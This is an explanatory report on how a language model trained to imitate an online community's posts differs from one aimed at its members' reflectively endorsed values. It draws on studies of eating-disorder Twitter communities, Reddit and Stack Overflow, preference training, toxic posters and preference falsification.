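# Imitating a community's discourse versus serving its members' endorsed values

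## What is the difference between a community's posts and its members' values?

A community's posts record what some of its members wrote, while its members' values are what they care about and want the community to be, whether or not they ever wrote it down. The difference matters when developers build a language model, a program that generates text, for an online community. They can train the model to write as the members write or to serve what the members would stand by after thinking it over. People describe both as "aligning a model with a community", but the two can require opposite behaviour.

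Suppose a beginner on a hobbyist programming forum asks why a loop never stops but doesn't include the code, and the regulars often mock such questions. An imitation model, meaning a model that developers train or instruct to write like a community's posters, would probably reply that nobody here is a mind reader and that the search box exists for a reason. If most members stopped to consider what a newcomer ought to get, they might prefer a reply that asks for the code, explains that such loops usually run forever because the condition for ending them never comes true, and links to the forum's guide for first posts. The mocking reply would still have higher fidelity, meaning that it more closely resembles the community's own posts.

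Something like this split exists on real sites. Stack Overflow (2018), a question-and-answer site for programmers, admitted on its blog that people who came to ask a question too often got "snarky or condescending comments". The same post described most contributors as generous and kind, and reported that active users regularly complained that the company had not done more to welcome outsiders. This is the company's account rather than a survey of users, but it fits a remark by one respondent in *How to Ask for Technical Help?* (2017), a study of how to write questions for the site, who worried that novices "get flamed" and never come back.

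How people treat newcomers can also shift quickly. Hoehle, Hui and Lanz studied a large deal-sharing platform that began reminding members to be considerate of newcomers. The reminder led members to write 54% more comments on newcomers' posts, and the comments were more positive. A model trained on comments from before the reminder would respond to newcomers differently from one trained on later comments, yet the reminder probably didn't change what members care about.

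### Four possible targets

An alignment target is whatever developers want an AI system to conform to. A model that works with a community has at least four possible targets, listed below from the easiest to the hardest to collect evidence about.

1. What members post. The evidence is an archive of the community's discourse, the body of text that its members have actually written.
2. What the community approves of. The evidence is acceptance signals, the traces of approval that behaviour leaves behind, such as upvotes, replies, or a moderator's decision to leave a post in place.
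3. What members say they value. Researchers have to ask, through surveys or interviews, and they have to reach people who rarely post.
4. What members would endorse after informed reflection. The evidence has to show which answers survive once people have learned the relevant facts and heard objections, so a single questionnaire is unlikely to be enough.

On the beginner's forum these could yield four different replies. The archive points to ordinary mockery, and the votes may point to the wittiest mockery. In a survey, members might express a general wish to be welcoming. On reflection, they might endorse something stricter and less friendly, because some unfriendly habits serve a purpose. Stack Overflow users, for example, treated "please" and "thank you" as noise, and when Stack Overflow considered dropping the rule, it acknowledged that the rule kept useful content easy to find.

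In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up a longer list for the case of one person and one AI system: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what people do instead of what they say. Posts and votes both belong with revealed preferences, while what members would endorse on reflection is closer to informed preferences and values.

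In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) trained models on the responses that communities accept. They describe acceptance as evidence of how norms operate in practice, not as endorsement or consent. Power, platform design and moderation all shape what is accepted, and acceptance mostly reflects the people most able or willing to take part. They also give a good reason to want community-specific models. A question about weight loss calls for a different reply on a medical forum than in a peer support group, even though the facts are the same.

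Preferences in general should not be equated with values either. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that because people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, preferences carry information about values and can stand in for them, but should not themselves be the target of alignment.

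Social scientists usually distinguish values, which are abstract priorities that hold across situations, such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular setting, such as disclosing one's sources (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*). A forum archive contains many posts that enforce norms, such as "show us what you tried". The value behind that norm may be that beginners learn to solve problems themselves, but a reply can enforce the norm in a way that keeps them from learning.

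### How a model learns

A language model learns to predict text by assigning a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the word that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten replies to a certain kind of question in a community's archive are sarcastic, a model that fits the archive well will put about 90% of its probability on sarcasm, whether members are proud of those replies or regret them.

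Developers train a language model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text. For a chat assistant, this text consists of dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and it can be much smaller than the pre-training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) against 4 trillion in pre-training, or roughly one part in 6,700. If developers instead fine-tune on a forum's archive, they get an imitation model.

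Preference training uses a different kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, its best-known form, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds they prefer and penalises the kinds they do not. This shifts the model's outputs away from what is common in text and towards what the judges approve of. Whether that serves a given community depends on who the judges are. Gerard and Volkova warn that outside annotators who decide what is "appropriate" for a marginalised or sensitive community may misrepresent it. Even judges from inside the community give quick verdicts rather than reflective ones.

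### What people do and what they ought to do

Descriptive claims are about how things are, such as "Regulars on this forum mock beginners." Normative claims are about how things ought to be, such as "Regulars should be patient with beginners," which no number of mocking posts can refute. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) gives the example of arguing that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. This argument is invalid because it lacks a normative premise. Gabriel applies the same point to AI, arguing that a system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be wrong in what they do and in what they already believe.

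The distinction has measurable effects on models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a counterpart from the same provider that had been fine-tuned and, typically, given preference training. They tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the counterparts predicted better about four times as often as the base models. They also predicted better about twice as often on simple choices between lotteries.

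The researchers attribute this to human judges rewarding cooperative and fair responses, while people in a long game bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. Training on approval therefore makes a model worse at predicting people when they behave in ways the judges would not approve of. Strategic games are quite different from forum threads, and hired judges may not approve of the same things a community values. Still, the experiment is good evidence that what people do and what they approve of are separate targets, and that training towards the second can make a model less accurate at predicting the first.

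Models can sometimes distinguish questions about what happens from questions about what should happen when the wording makes clear which is being asked. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asked six models both kinds of question about social groups. A well-calibrated model distinguishes between groups when it predicts and treats them equally when it decides. Several models did this, but two of the six stopped fitting the pattern when the researchers removed the wording that marked a question as descriptive. A newcomer's question on a forum has no such wording, so the model's training determines which kind of question its reply answers.

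### Two meanings of "aligned"

In one usage, a model is aligned with a group when it resembles the group. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, fine-tuned models on tweets from communities concerned with dieting and body image, including one that promotes eating disorders. They counted a model as better aligned the more closely its tweets resembled the community's in content, style, toxicity and harm. This is sensible for their purpose, because they wanted a stand-in that researchers could question to find communities at risk, and one that left out the harmful beliefs would have been useless for that.

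In the other usage, a model is aligned with people when it serves them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic thinks its Claude models should behave, separates helpfulness from pleasing the user. It accepts reliance on the model that the user "would endorse on reflection". Someone who wants working code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has asked to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help. This standard concerns individual users, and extending it to a community raises the further problem of whose reflection counts.

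Kim and colleagues use the terms "mimetic" and "anchored" for a related contrast, between copying human behaviour and tying a machine to values that do not depend on that behaviour. Most of the literature is less explicit. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment, drawn from a large archive of language-technology research. Their annotators labelled each paper's alignment target, and the most common label was "underspecified". The papers also often did not define the population in question.

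### Who is a member?

In this report, a community is a group of people who gather online around a shared interest or purpose, whether they write or only read. Its boundaries are vague. Chu and colleagues identified communities as clusters of Twitter users who often retweeted one another, so a person could belong to one without joining anything. They acknowledge that an approximation of a community's behaviour leaves out members of minority groups.

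A formal list of members would not identify everyone who posts in a community. In September 2025 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums, replaced the member count on each forum's page with figures for visitors and contributions (Tubefilter, 2025). Reddit explained that people can post or comment in most of its communities without being members, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today.

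Even the people who post may not be regular members. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit's forum about the chatbot, 89,346 people had posted, and the median poster had done so once. About half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time, and only 32 people had made more than 50 posts. The number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. Much of the archive therefore comes from people who may have had no lasting tie to the forum, which is nearly the opposite of the common worry that a loud clique dominates an archive.

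Lurkers read a community's posts but seldom or never write their own. An old rule of thumb is that 90% of participants contribute nothing, 9% contribute a little and 1% create most of the new content. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) repeats the rule but warns that the numbers may not be exact. It adds that lurkers and posters both come for information and answers, and that one of the main reasons lurkers give for not posting is that they had no need to. If the rule is even roughly right, an imitation model learns nothing directly from most of the people who would read its replies.

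Moderators pose a different difficulty because they shape the archive by deleting posts as well as writing them. People who have left are missing from the recent record, and some of them left because of what it contains. According to *No Love Among Haters* (2023), members of online health communities commonly cite other users' negative emotions as a reason for leaving. The same work mentions pro-anorexia communities whose members keep out newcomers they regard as fakes, so members can disagree about who belongs. Leaving former members out of the count makes a hostile forum's members seem more content with it than they were, but counting all of them gives a say to people who may no longer care what happens there.

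These distinctions leave two questions open. The first is whether an imitation model is a form of community alignment at all, or only a representation of a community that someone might use for other purposes. The second is how to interpret the model's failures. When an imitation model insults the beginner with the endless loop, the cause might be the members' values, which people post, the training method, or the decision to use an imitation model as an assistant. Each would need a different remedy.

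## How is a model trained to write like a community, and what counts as success?

To build an imitation model, researchers collect a community's posts and fine-tune an existing language model to write similar ones. They usually judge the model by how closely its posts resemble the originals. Chu and colleagues did this for Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image, and their method involves many choices that can make the model differ from the community.

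The researchers first searched Twitter for terms related to eating disorders, weight loss and body image, and collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users had posted between October 2022 and March 2023. They then used an algorithm to find clusters of users who often retweeted one another, and formed six communities from the largest clusters. One promotes eating disorders and another attacks the people who promote them. The other four discuss the keto diet, weight-loss drugs, body image, and healthy living.

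Next they dropped retweets and replies from each community's archive, stripped out links, hashtags and emojis, and ranked the remaining tweets by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. They kept the 10,000 tweets with the lowest perplexity from each community, or all of them where there were fewer. This removes garbled text, but it probably also favours conventional tweets over ones full of in-group slang. Dropping replies also removes examples of members answering one another, which a model for the beginner's programming forum would most need.

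Finally, the researchers turned the tweets into training examples. Each example pairs an instruction, such as "What would you tweet?", with a real tweet, verbatim, as the correct response. They wrote 20 instructions and assigned them at random. They also mixed in 52,000 general examples so that the model would still follow other kinds of instruction. Earlier imitators such as CommunityLM could only continue a text. For each community, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3, a model whose weights Meta has made public. Training each copy took about three hours.

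### What the training objective rewards

Fine-tuning applies the penalty described in the previous section to whole posts. If the archive contains N posts, and post yⱼ appeared in context xⱼ, training minimises their average negative log-probability:

loss = −(1/N) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to post y in context x. For a given context, such as a beginner's question posted without code, q(y | x) is the share of the archive's replies that read y. The average loss in that context equals the entropy of q, which does not depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible model reproduces the archive's frequencies.

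Those frequencies come from individual people. If poster i wrote a share g(i | x) of the replies in this context, and fᵢ(y | x) is how often that person's replies read y, then

q(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) fᵢ(y | x)

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to describe what a model learns from many authors. The target is a mixture of the posters, each weighted by their share of the posts in that context.

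Suppose the forum's archive has 100 replies to questions without code. One regular wrote 80 of them and mocked the beginner in 90% of those. Another wrote 20 and mocked the beginner in 10%. A model that imitates the archive as closely as possible will mock the beginner in 74% of its replies (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the two regulars counted equally, the figure would be 50%. Even a thousand members who read these threads and dislike the mockery would not change either figure if they never reply.

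The weights in Chu and colleagues' work are cruder than this, because "What would you tweet?" doesn't indicate the topic or the conversation. A person's weight is therefore roughly their share of the tweets left after filtering. The community's boundaries were based on retweets, so people who only retweeted helped define the community but contributed nothing to the training text.

Weighting people by how much they post in a context can help. Abreu and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who comment on questions of law more often than other people do, so a model trained on everyone's comments gives lawyers more weight on those questions, as it should. An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), assumed that every author was equally likely to write in every context. But weighting by participation only helps if the right people post. If the patient members of a forum avoid beginners' threads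 because of the mockery, the weights favour the people least suited to answering.

How developers sample text from the finished model also matters. They often lower its "temperature", which makes its most probable outputs even more likely. In one of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, 100 simulated authors each knew only a fifth of a set of facts, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. This worked because the authors made different mistakes, which cancelled out. But low temperature can also exaggerate a habit that most posters share, so a model that should mock 74% of the time might do so almost always.

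No real model reaches the ideal mixture. Ten thousand tweets cover few contexts well, and the model fills the gaps with what it learned in pre-training. Even a model that matched the forum's overall frequencies exactly could sound like a mocking regular in one reply and a kind one in the next.

### How Chu and colleagues scored their models

Chu and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model for tweets on 27 topics and discarded any too close to a real tweet, so that copying wouldn't count as success. Their criterion was that the more closely the generated tweets resemble the real ones, "the better aligned the LLM [large language model] is with the community". For comparison, they used a model that was not fine-tuned but had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt.

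| What they measured | How they measured it | Result for the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: recognisable origin | A classifier guessed which of the six communities each tweet came from | Score of 0.53, against 0.40 for the prompted model (1 is perfect) |
| Authenticity: meaning | Statistical distance between generated and real tweets | Closer than the prompted model in five of six communities |
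| Authenticity: expert judgement | One annotator chose the better match from pairs of tweets | Preferred in 248 of 300 pairs |
| Emotional tone | Software scored eleven emotions, such as anger and joy | Closer in most communities |
| Toxicity | Software scored hostile language | Closer in most communities |
| Harm | Two specialists labelled tweets that promote unhealthy dieting or treat bodies as objects | Closer match to the real mix of harmful content |

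Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting on most of these measures. On meaning, the exception was the community discussing weight-loss drugs, where the fine-tuned model's tweets were about twice as far from the real ones as the prompted model's. The evidence on harm is also limited, because the specialists labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real, and agreed on a category of harm for only 41.

The last two rows of the table show that a model can meet this criterion by writing harmful text. One of the communities promotes eating disorders, so a model that wrote less harmful tweets than its members do would count as less well aligned. Similarly, GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, would count as better aligned the more faithfully it reproduced the board's abuse.

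The toxicity of a community's writing is a poor guide to its values. The community with the most toxic tweets was the one that criticises eating-disorder content as toxic and harmful. A model that copied its hostility would write like its members, but might do little for the people they presumably want to protect.

Chu and colleagues then gave their models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, asking each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. The model of the community that promotes eating disorders showed the highest risk, followed by the keto model, while the model of the community that opposes such content showed low risk. This ordering is plausible, but nobody compared the answers with those of actual members. The researchers had also named the communities after the topics of their tweets, so it isn't surprising that models trained on those tweets gave answers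 that fit the names.

### Letting a stronger model write the training data

Raw posts are noisy and are seldom written as answers to questions, so in *Community-Cross-Instruct*, He, Chu and colleagues (2024) first used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to turn them into questions and answers. They collected posts from five political and three diet forums on Reddit and sorted them by topic. They then gave GPT-4o batches of 50 comments per forum and asked it to write questions, along with the answer each forum's members would give. On marijuana taxes, for example, it answered for the liberal forum that the money should fund public services, and for the anarcho-capitalist forum that taxes should be minimal or zero.

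The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the open-ended questions and tested them on the multiple-choice questions. They call GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers "semi-ground truths", meaning that they treat the answers as correct on the assumption that GPT-4o has represented the community faithfully.

To check this assumption, He and colleagues had people search the forums and answer some of the questions themselves. These annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 50% to 75% of the questions, depending on the forum, which is well above chance for questions with four options. The researchers call the agreement strong for most forums. That seems generous, because on the forum for people with eating disorders, half of the "correct" answers differed from the annotators'. The researchers also tried to ask members directly, but moderators removed the posts and some forums banned their accounts. The answer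 key therefore relies on how GPT-4o and the annotators read the archive, not on members' own answers.

On this test, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 gave the expected answer to 60% of the political questions and 69% of the diet questions. The same model without fine-tuning, when told only the name of the forum, scored 62% and 66%. Much of the apparent alignment could therefore come from what the model had already learned about such groups, including stereotypes.

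Distillation also changes what the model imitates. Training on verbatim posts preserves disagreement in proportion to how often people post each view, but in distillation GPT-4o writes one answer per forum, so a minority view can disappear. The researchers also told GPT-4o to write questions on which the forums would differ, which may exaggerate the differences between them.

### Good resemblance overall, poor resemblance post by post

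Most of these tests compare one large body of text with another, so a model can pass them even if it can't predict how the community would respond to anything in particular. *Handle with Care* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tests this ability with CARE, a benchmark of 9,947 real comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote a comment on each article under three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the article. In the second, it also saw the community's name. In the third, it saw the community's description as well and had to reason step by step about the community's values. GPT-5 then labelled the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments.

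Knowing the community helped the models reproduce its general profile, such as how negative its members are on average compared with other communities. But Wen and colleagues report that these gains "largely collapse" for individual posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude to an article 63% of the time without knowing which community it was, 62% with the name, and 60% with the description and the reasoning.

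For example, about 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it saw only the article. With the description and the reasoning, its share fell to 22%, almost exactly the real figure. But its comments matched the tone of a real comment on the same article 31% of the time, down from 36%. The model had apparently learned how often to be sarcastic, but not when. If a community is sarcastic in 22 of 100 threads and a model is sarcastic in 22 picked at random, both will be sarcastic in only about five.

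Some of this failure was unavoidable, because members of a community react differently to the same news. Even the most upvoted real comment matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, so 63% is not far from the practical limit. The models did worse at ranking articles by how warmly the community would receive them. The rank correlation between their attitudes and the real ones was at most 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the top real comment.

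The benefits were also uneven. Between the first condition and the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro's match on tone improved for 71 communities and worsened for 103. The study is limited evidence about imitation models because Wen and colleagues prompted their models instead of fine-tuning them and took only the most upvoted comments under each article as the real reactions. Those comments are not a fair sample of everything members wrote.

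Measures of success can also conflict. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on comments from Reddit forums about urban well-being and compared five ways of dividing users into communities. When they grouped users by forum, a classifier was best able to tell which community the output was meant to represent, but the output was least similar to real text. When they grouped users by what they wrote about and how, the reverse was true. Easily recognised output may exaggerate a community's distinctive traits, which is a reason for caution about the first row of the table above, which rewards recognisability.

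*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict between style and content. The researchers had nine models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after they tuned the models and prompts, a classifier could tell the imitations from real replies 70–80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Toxicity and emotion were among the features that distinguished them. The changes that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar in meaning to the user's real reply. When the researchers generated 20 replies and picked the most human-sounding one and the one closest in meaning to the real reply, they picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, barely more often than chance.

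The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Pagan and colleagues found that adding fine-tuning to a detailed prompt sometimes made the output easier to detect. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models consistently produced text closer to real posts than prompted models did, although classifiers could still distinguish their text from real posts.

### Why chat assistants make poor imitators

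Many of these projects started from chat assistants, which developers had already trained to give answers that people approve of. That training seems to interfere with imitation. Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people far better in multi-round games, but their assistant counterparts did better in one-shot games.

The switch also happens within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the assistants predicted better in 61 pairs and the base models in 32. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4. They still won about five to one when both models received identical plain text, so formatting doesn't explain their advantage. The assistants didn't lose the one-shot games, so a general loss of capability doesn't explain it either. In those games, the assistants' predictions were closer to what game theory prescribes, and people's choices are often fairly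 close to it too. People depart from game theory once they have a history with someone, and that is when the base models predict better.

It isn't obvious which kind of game a forum thread resembles. It is a first encounter for the beginner with the endless loop, but it may be more like round 200 for a regular who has answered the same question for years. If so, an assistant would probably predict a more patient reply than the beginner will get.

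Other evidence supports this. *SimBench* (2025) found that assistants simulate people's answers better than base models do when most people agree on a question, and worse when people are divided. The gap doesn't seem to be closing in newer models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base and assistant versions across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The difference in how well they matched human behaviour, measured as a standardised effect size, grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

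Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* why preference training can move a model away from what people write. This training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with how much people like it. If a model already matches what people write, any such reweighting makes the match worse, unless people like all the responses equally. The researchers tested this on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, which people had both written and voted on. Models that gave extra weight to popular answers were worse at predicting unseen human answers than models that weighted every answer equally. Favouring unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random had the same effect.

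Methods that learn from what a community accepts, such as *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, have a different objective from plain imitation, even when all their training data comes from the community. Weighting every answer equally, as plain imitation does, still isn't neutral between members, because it gives the most weight to those who write the most answers.

### What a faithful imitator is useful for

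An imitation model is useful when someone wants to know what a community would say, including things its members might regret. Yuan and colleagues suggest that using a preference-trained assistant to stand in for people may be "a category error". Researchers could use an imitator to compare how communities talk about a subject, or to explore a group they cannot easily survey. Chu and colleagues hope their model will help moderators find communities that put their members at risk, with people reviewing its output.

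Before changing the rules for first posts, the programming forum's moderators could give a model trained to write like its members a few hundred typical beginners' questions and see how often it mocks the person asking. Mocking replies are useful here because they show the moderators how newcomers are likely to be treated. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the moderators should trust the overall rate more than the model's prediction for any one question. They would also do better to start from a base model, since a model already trained as an assistant might make the forum look kinder than it is.

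Yuan and colleagues warn that a model that imitates a community faithfully can also be used for impersonation, manipulation and social engineering. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to mass-produce harmful material, and say they will share their code only with researchers who have a legitimate purpose. They also worry that a model that labels a whole group as ill will be wrong about some of its members, and that people who expect this kind of profiling may stop talking openly in places where they had found support.

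## Why do a community's posts differ from what its members think?

A model could copy a forum's archive perfectly and still be badly wrong about what the forum's members think. A few people usually write most of the text, members hide views that they expect others to dislike, many posts are partly performances, and people who can't stand the tone tend to leave. Developers can compensate for heavy posters by giving their posts less weight in training. The other distortions are much harder to undo, because the missing views were never posted.

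### A few people write most of the text

Kim and Noh (2026), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed about 260 million comments that 6.2 million people posted on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of the comments, while the least active 40% wrote 15%. In a sample, a classifier labelled 60% of comments by the most active 1% as uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% of those by the least active 40%. The archive therefore makes the typical commenter look more hostile than they are. The gap was especially wide for political news, so it may be smaller on a programming forum.

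On Reddit, an even smaller group writes a large share of the comments. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) studied some 1.8 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They scored them with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, and counted an account as abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. Only 3.1% of the accounts that commented met this definition, yet they wrote 33% of all comments. About 3% of these accounts' comments were toxic, and toxic comments made up 0.8% of the total. Some of the concentration may arise because people who comment more have more chances to exceed the threshold once.

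Readers seem to know roughly how much of the text toxic accounts write but to overestimate how many such accounts there are. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 Americans in total. After reading how Kumar and colleagues had defined a toxic comment, respondents guessed on average that 43% of Reddit's users had posted one. In one of the studies, 185 people showed that they understood the definition by sorting 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic with high accuracy, and all but eight of them still guessed too high. In another, respondents guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content, close to the true 33%. Anyone who infers the share of hostile members from how often an imitation model is hostile would risk the same mistake.

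People also misjudge what others want to see. Lee and colleagues found that their respondents wanted less harmful content online but underestimated how much the average American agreed. In an experiment with 611 people, those who learned the true figures made this error less than a control group that read about how Reddit began. They also felt more positive and thought Americans' moral character was declining less, but their general trust in people didn't change.

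The 3% figure depends on a strict threshold for counting a comment as severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues lowered the threshold, the share of accounts with at least one such comment rose to 14% at a score of 0.8 and 33% at 0.5. Many of the extra accounts are probably false alarms. Kumar and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that, among accounts that had never crossed the strict threshold, only about one in five comments flagged at 0.5 was actually toxic.

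Toxicity seems to be more widespread on Twitter than on Reddit. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) studied tweets from 2014 to early 2022 by a representative sample of US users. A small fraction of users produced a disproportionate amount of the toxic content, but a "significant fraction" had posted at least some highly toxic tweets. Habibi and colleagues conclude that removing such tweets would affect a wide range of users. Their data covered a much longer period than the Reddit study and their toxicity score was broader, so more users had a chance to post something that counted as toxic.

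The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the abusive accounts that Kumar and colleagues could classify, occasional offenders wrote about 70% of the toxic comments and serial abusers wrote 3%, though typically only 2.4% of what an occasional offender posted was toxic. Most toxic text on Reddit therefore came from busy members who were usually civil. If the programming forum is similar, the person who mocks the beginner whose code loops endlessly is more likely to be a helpful regular in a bad mood than a dedicated troll.

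### People hide disagreement

Counting people instead of posts would not solve the problem, because not everyone posts what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of how others will react. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, summarise his account as a trade-off between what people stand to gain or lose from the issue, what speaking up would do to their reputation, and how much they need to be honest about their views.

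*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* (Brown, Lewandowsky and Huang, 2022) models a similar compromise mathematically. In one example, Alison's private politics are at 0.3 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), while the views her neighbours express cluster around 0.7. Saying 0.3 would make her look extreme, and agreeing with her neighbours would feel false, so she says 0.48, and anyone who read only her posts would take her for a centrist.

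When many people do this at once, they can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most others accept it, and act accordingly. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) gives the example of 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation.

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence" explains how such a misperception can grow. People who think their view is unpopular keep quiet, which makes the view look rarer, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet too. Vilone and Polizzi (2024) simulated a version of this process in *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system*. In one simulation, about 18% of the agents always voiced a minority view, while the rest sometimes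 repeated whatever most of their neighbours were saying. More than 80% of the agents privately held the majority view, but it made up only about 60% of the opinions agents typically saw around them.

A network's structure can add to the illusion. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016), in *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, showed that if the best-connected people share a trait, 60–80% of people in a network can see it in most of their contacts even though only 5% have it. Vilone and Polizzi found that this effect explained only a small part of the misperception in their simulation. It probably matters even less on a forum, where everyone can read the same threads.

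People may even punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, demonstrated this with a fake wine tasting. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine. A and B were identical, and C had vinegar added. Before grading the wines, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by a computer. All four rated A highly and B poorly. Another simulated taster then gave A and B the same grade.

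Just over half of the students went along with the group and marked B below A. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters, either publicly or anonymously. Those who had conformed graded the lone dissenter below their fellow conformists in public, but above them when grading anonymously. Willer and colleagues argue that people who conform under pressure criticise dissenters to look sincere.

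A regular on the programming forum might therefore join in the mockery despite privately finding it unkind, and then attack someone who answers a beginner patiently. Someone who posts "stop spoon-feeding people" might be glad to see the norm disappear, even though the post looks like excellent evidence of what members value.

The wine experiment had only 27 conformists, split between the public and anonymous conditions, but Willer and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which people judged an academic text. A third showed that observers tend to see enforcers as true believers. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences often notice the ulterior motive. If so, people gain less by enforcing a norm insincerely, and may do it less often than the experiments suggest.

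People's public behavior can change quickly when they learn what others think. In experiments, Bursztyn and colleagues found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and eventual election victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views publicly. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new college students discuss how students misjudge one another's attitudes to drinking. Four to six months later, these students reported drinking significantly less than students whose discussion had focused on individual decisions. An archive from before such a change may be poor evidence of what people privately thought at the time.

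Evidence for the spiral of silence online is mixed. Oswald and colleagues recruited 520 Reddit users in the United States, divided them among six private forums, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Among those who posted, people who saw their views as further from the group's wrote more comments, the opposite of what the original theory predicts. The participants were mostly liberal and largely agreed with one another, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who face a hostile majority.

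### Posts are performances

Even without pressure to conform, people don't always post what they think. They often write to amuse their audience, provoke it or show that they belong.

An ironic writer says something they don't mean and relies on readers to notice. If a regular replies to the endless-loop question with "Congratulations, you've invented a space heater", nobody on the forum will think he means it. It is less clear whether he despises beginners or is teasing this one as he would a friend. Trolls write to get a reaction and may have no opinion on the subject. A forum whose regulars greet one another with insults as part of their in-group style may be friendly, but a newcomer who gets the same greeting can't know that.

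Suppose two regulars each post "Real programmers don't need help with loops." One means it, and the other is making fun of people who do. A model trained on their posts learns how probable that sentence is after a beginner's question, and that probability is the same whatever the writers meant. No method that looks only at the sentence can tell the two apart, because its input is the same in both cases. Context can help, such as a "/s" to mark sarcasm, a reply that plays along, or the writer's other posts. But an imitation model can learn to use these signals correctly without anyone finding out what the writers value.

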